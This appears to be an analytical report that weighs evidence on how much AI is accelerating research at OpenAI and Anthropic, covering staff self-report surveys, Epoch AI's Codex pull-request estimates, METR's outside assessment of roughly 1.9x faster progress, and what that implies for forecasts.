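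The company's other numbers measure activity. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, but running time is a poor measure of the quality of the results. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. OpenAI says the use of more expensive models can explain part of such a rise.

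OpenAI surveyed 101 people about how much they valued frontier agents, asking what they would give up to keep them for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means that 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, or about 1.67 times as much per person. The serial labor acceleration would be lower, since adding people helps less than making the same people faster. The question was also hypothetical, so the answers had no consequences for anyone's team. In interviews, researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment, though they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

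OpenAI's charts suggest that its research has not grown at the same rate as its code. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) reads the charts as showing roughly eight times as many lines of code per contributor, while the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled out. Anthropic reports about the same rise in code. If that reading is right, most of OpenAI's extra code has not led to extra experiments. A shortage of computing power could explain this, since every experiment needs some, and researchers may also be running better experiments. In September OpenAI cautioned that research as a whole would probably not speed up as much as its measures of activity suggested.

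### The effort behind Codex

The code for Codex is public, so outsiders can examine what OpenAI's engineers produce. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collected 7,524 pull requests merged between April 2025 and June 2026. It had three AI models estimate how long each would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and used the middle estimate. It then divided each pull request's hours evenly among the days its author worked on it and totaled each person's hours per day. The main analysis covers 41 core contributors.

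On 8.2% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026 (interval 6.8% to 9.9%), they produced code that would have taken more than 24 hours by hand. The share was 2.0% a year earlier, but that figure comes from only 101 days, about two of which exceeded 24 hours. It was 1% or less for the rest of 2025, so almost all of the increase came in 2026. Nobody can do that much work by hand in a day, so if the estimates are right, AI must have done a lot of the work on those days.

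The estimates may well be wrong, though. The three models ranked the pull requests almost identically, but their estimates of the hours differed, and the highest estimate for a typical pull request was 2.5 times the lowest. If the true times were half the estimates, some of the 24-hour days would be 12-hour days, which a determined engineer could manage without AI. A constant error would not explain why the share rose, but the error would have grown if the models overestimate the effort behind wordy code and the code has become wordier. Epoch AI told the models that line counts were a weak guide to effort, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

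Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved, because AI also changes what engineers choose to build. Even so, on about 75% of days in the latest quarter, the work a core contributor to Codex merged would have taken less than 12 hours to write by hand, which one person could do in a long day. The count excludes work outside the Codex repository.

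## How far can Anthropic staff's estimates of their own gains be trusted?

Anthropic has repeatedly surveyed its staff on how much AI helps them. In August 2025 they estimated an average gain of 50%, and by March 2026 the median answer was about 4x. The surveys reached different groups, so comparing the two figures doesn't give a reliable trend. All the surveys also rely on people judging their own speed.

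### The August 2025 survey

Anthropic (2025) published the first results on 2 December 2025, from a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them and an analysis of 200,000 Claude Code transcripts. On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28% and 20%. One in seven reported a current gain of more than 100%. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work to Claude, and engineers described going back and forth with it and checking its output.

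Respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* chose from ranges such as "I get 40-60% more done in the same time". The average therefore depends on the number Anthropic assigned to each range, especially the top one, which covered every gain above 100%. There were six ranges for gains but only one answer for losses, so those whom AI slowed slightly had to choose the same answer as those it slowed badly. The answers also measure how much work people thought they got done, not how valuable it was.

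Anthropic got 68 of the 132 responses by posting in its Slack channels and the other 64 by messaging 207 people on 20 teams, so more than two thirds of the people it messaged did not answer. It acknowledges that people with strong opinions about Claude, good or bad, may have been more likely to respond. The survey was not anonymous (the first question asked for a name), and respondents were rating their own employer's product. The figures for the year before are even less reliable, because they depend on people's memory of how much older models had helped them.

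One check is whether the averages fit together. Suppose Claude assists with 59% of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and the other 41% takes as long as before. By the formula for partial speedup, the whole job goes 1.5 times faster only if the assisted part goes about 2.3 times faster:

1 / (0.41 + 0.59/2.3) ≈ 1.5

A one-hour task would then take 26 minutes, a far larger saving than the 21% in Google's trial. If the 59% instead refers to how staff divide their time now, a speedup of about 1.85x on the assisted part would be enough to produce the gain they report.

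The same calculation for the year before gives about 2.5x, or 1.7x on the alternative reading. By the staff's figures, then, Claude sped up each assisted task about as much in August 2025 as it had a year earlier, and nearly all of the improvement came from using it more widely. People may have started giving Claude harder tasks, on which it saved less time. But the models had improved considerably by then, and respondents may instead have inferred their gain from how often they used Claude.

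Both calculations assume a fixed mix of tasks, but the mix had changed. Staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise, which comes to 16% of all their work. If these shares refer to output, someone who used to complete 100 tasks now completes 150, of which 24 are extras such as dashboards, documentation and small repairs. Counting only the other 126, the gain is 26%. Unless the extras are worth more than ordinary work, the gain in value is between 26% and 50%.

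Anthropic says that a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer "roughly corroborates" the 50% productivity gain its staff reported. However, the 50% is relative to working without Claude, while the 67% is relative to engineers' output before they adopted Claude Code, when many already used Claude in other ways. A closer comparison is the gain staff reported during the year, from 1.2x to 1.5x, which is a rise of 25%. Pull requests rose more than twice as much as that. Engineers may have split their work into smaller changes, or the company may have changed in other ways at the same time, so the count is weak support for the survey.

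The transcripts are better evidence of Claude's growing independence than of time saved. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input in each transcript rose from an average of 9.8 actions to 21.2, and the average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. But a long run saves no time if the resulting code is bad. Some staff said they spent much more time on certain tasks with Claude, because they had to debug its code or work out what the code did.

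### Anthropic's reply to METR's trial

In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Anthropic replies that AI did badly there under particular conditions, such as large codebases and a need for unwritten knowledge, and that its own staff avoid delegating such tasks. One engineer said it was quicker to do a job than to give Claude all the necessary background on the team's code. Anthropic suggests that its staff have learned which tasks to delegate, a skill it says the trial did not take into account.

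This is a reasonable explanation of why Anthropic's staff might gain more than the trial's participants did, but it is weaker support for their ability to estimate the gain. The participants could also choose not to use AI, and they still misjudged its effect. And some Anthropic staff told interviewers that they preferred to use Claude on code they knew well, where they could check its work.

### From 2x to 4x

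Anthropic continued to survey staff and reported the results in the system cards for new models, though the samples for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were small. According to a thread quoted in *wunan's shortform* on LessWrong, one early card gave a median self-reported gain of 2x and a mean of more than 3x among heavy users. The thread's writer suspected that the numbers were inflated. A mean so far above the median implies that a few people gave very high answers. Heavy users are also most likely to find AI useful, so their median probably overstates the gain for the rest of the staff.

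Anthropic also used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. Modest answers from staff helped that argument. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey was little evidence either way. It criticized the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not made public.

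The March 2026 survey was much larger. The median answer from 130 staff was about 4x, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's survey of technical workers covered the same month, and its medians for value were well below its median of 3x for speed. If Anthropic's respondents were thinking mainly of speed, the value gain was probably well below 4x. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers in its survey. They may have been more cautious because they knew about the 2025 trial, or AI may have helped less with their kind of work.

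Greenblatt estimated that the serial labor acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55x, rather than 4x. Greenblatt also calculated that a true 4x speedup of staff would make AI progress only about 1.75x faster. Progress speeds up less than staff because working faster doesn't give researchers more computing power for experiments.

This conversion is equivalent to raising the staff speedup to the power of 0.4. If the same power applies to smaller speedups, Greenblatt's 1.55x means that AI progress was about 1.2x as fast as it would have been without AI. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5x, based on the amount of code, would mean about 1.45x. These differences are large enough to affect how quickly a company's models improve, which outsiders can measure without relying on staff's estimates of their own productivity.

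### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR attempted that measurement and published the results on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team also saw staff surveys and scores for unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

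The main published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on how METR analyzes the scores. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4x. METR says this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes this judgment to most of the METR staff who worked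 on the assessment.

The estimate based on benchmark scores is better evidence than a survey because the scores don't depend on anyone's impression of their own speed. But the benchmarks cover tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models are approaching the top score on many of these benchmarks. The comparison period also includes August 2025, when staff already thought AI was making them 50% more productive, so the estimate compares more help from AI with less. The gain over having no AI may be larger.

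Scores alone can't show why progress sped up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training models.

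Readers can't check the 80% because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. METR also looked at staff surveys and interviewed employees, so the 80% may rest partly on the kind of self-report that an outside assessment would ideally test.

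METR took no payment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to AI companies in future if it criticizes the redactions.

Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. In a report published in August 2026, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one indicator in the private version.

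A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI automation is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concludes from it that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In its draft listing papers, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

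Anthropic had reasons both to understate and to overstate its gains. A figure below two kept it under its own threshold, while faster progress could appeal to investors. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that METR published its findings as the company was preparing to go public, and less than two months after Amodei had urged the industry to slow down.

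The newest system cards also estimate how much faster AI progress has become, so they are easier to compare with METR's assessment than with the 4x survey. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports estimates of at least 1.5x from the card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7x from one for Haiku, Anthropic's line of smaller models. Adding more recent internal models raises the estimate to METR's 1.9x.

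### What twice the progress implies about staff

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra treats progress as coming from more training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must supply all the extra progress. For total progress to double, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before if they used to supply half of it, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to supply two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about AI's share of the acceleration.

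Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in the same kind of formula that Kwa used for code and other work:

rate of algorithmic progress = (labor)^0.5 × (experiment compute)^0.5

If experiment compute keeps growing as before, improving algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labor, because the labor required rises with the square of the speedup. Good ideas also run out sooner when researchers find them faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more labor over time. Cotra's rough guess for the present is a 10x serial labor acceleration, the same measure as Greenblatt's 1.55x.

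According to Cotra, Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12x from internal models. If the true gain is 10x, they are not exaggerating much. But the close match between these figures depends on uncertain assumptions. If labor counts for two thirds of algorithmic progress instead of half, a gain of about 3x to 5x is enough to explain the acceleration, before allowing for scarcer ideas. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, which would not surprise METR, Cotra's original steps give a gain of 2.1x to 2.6x even if AI caused all of the acceleration. Staff would then be overestimating their gain about fivefold.

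Forecasters have nevertheless given METR's assessment a lot of weight. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "single biggest source" behind the AI Futures Project's much shorter timeline forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues take it to mean that AI has sped up progress by 1.7x, which is roughly the result of crediting AI with 80% of the increase from 1x to 1.9x. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speedup, between 1.15x and 1.3x for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

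Lifland and colleagues also ran their model assuming a 1.2x acceleration from AI in May 2026, which is about what Greenblatt's 1.55x for staff implies. On that assumption, AI's contribution would have grown from 20% to 70% extra progress in six months. If nobody deliberately slows development substantially, they all now expect that in 2027 there will be AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Extending the trend in staff's self-reported gains gives a later date, mid-2028, even though Lifland and colleagues warn that self-reports may be too optimistic.
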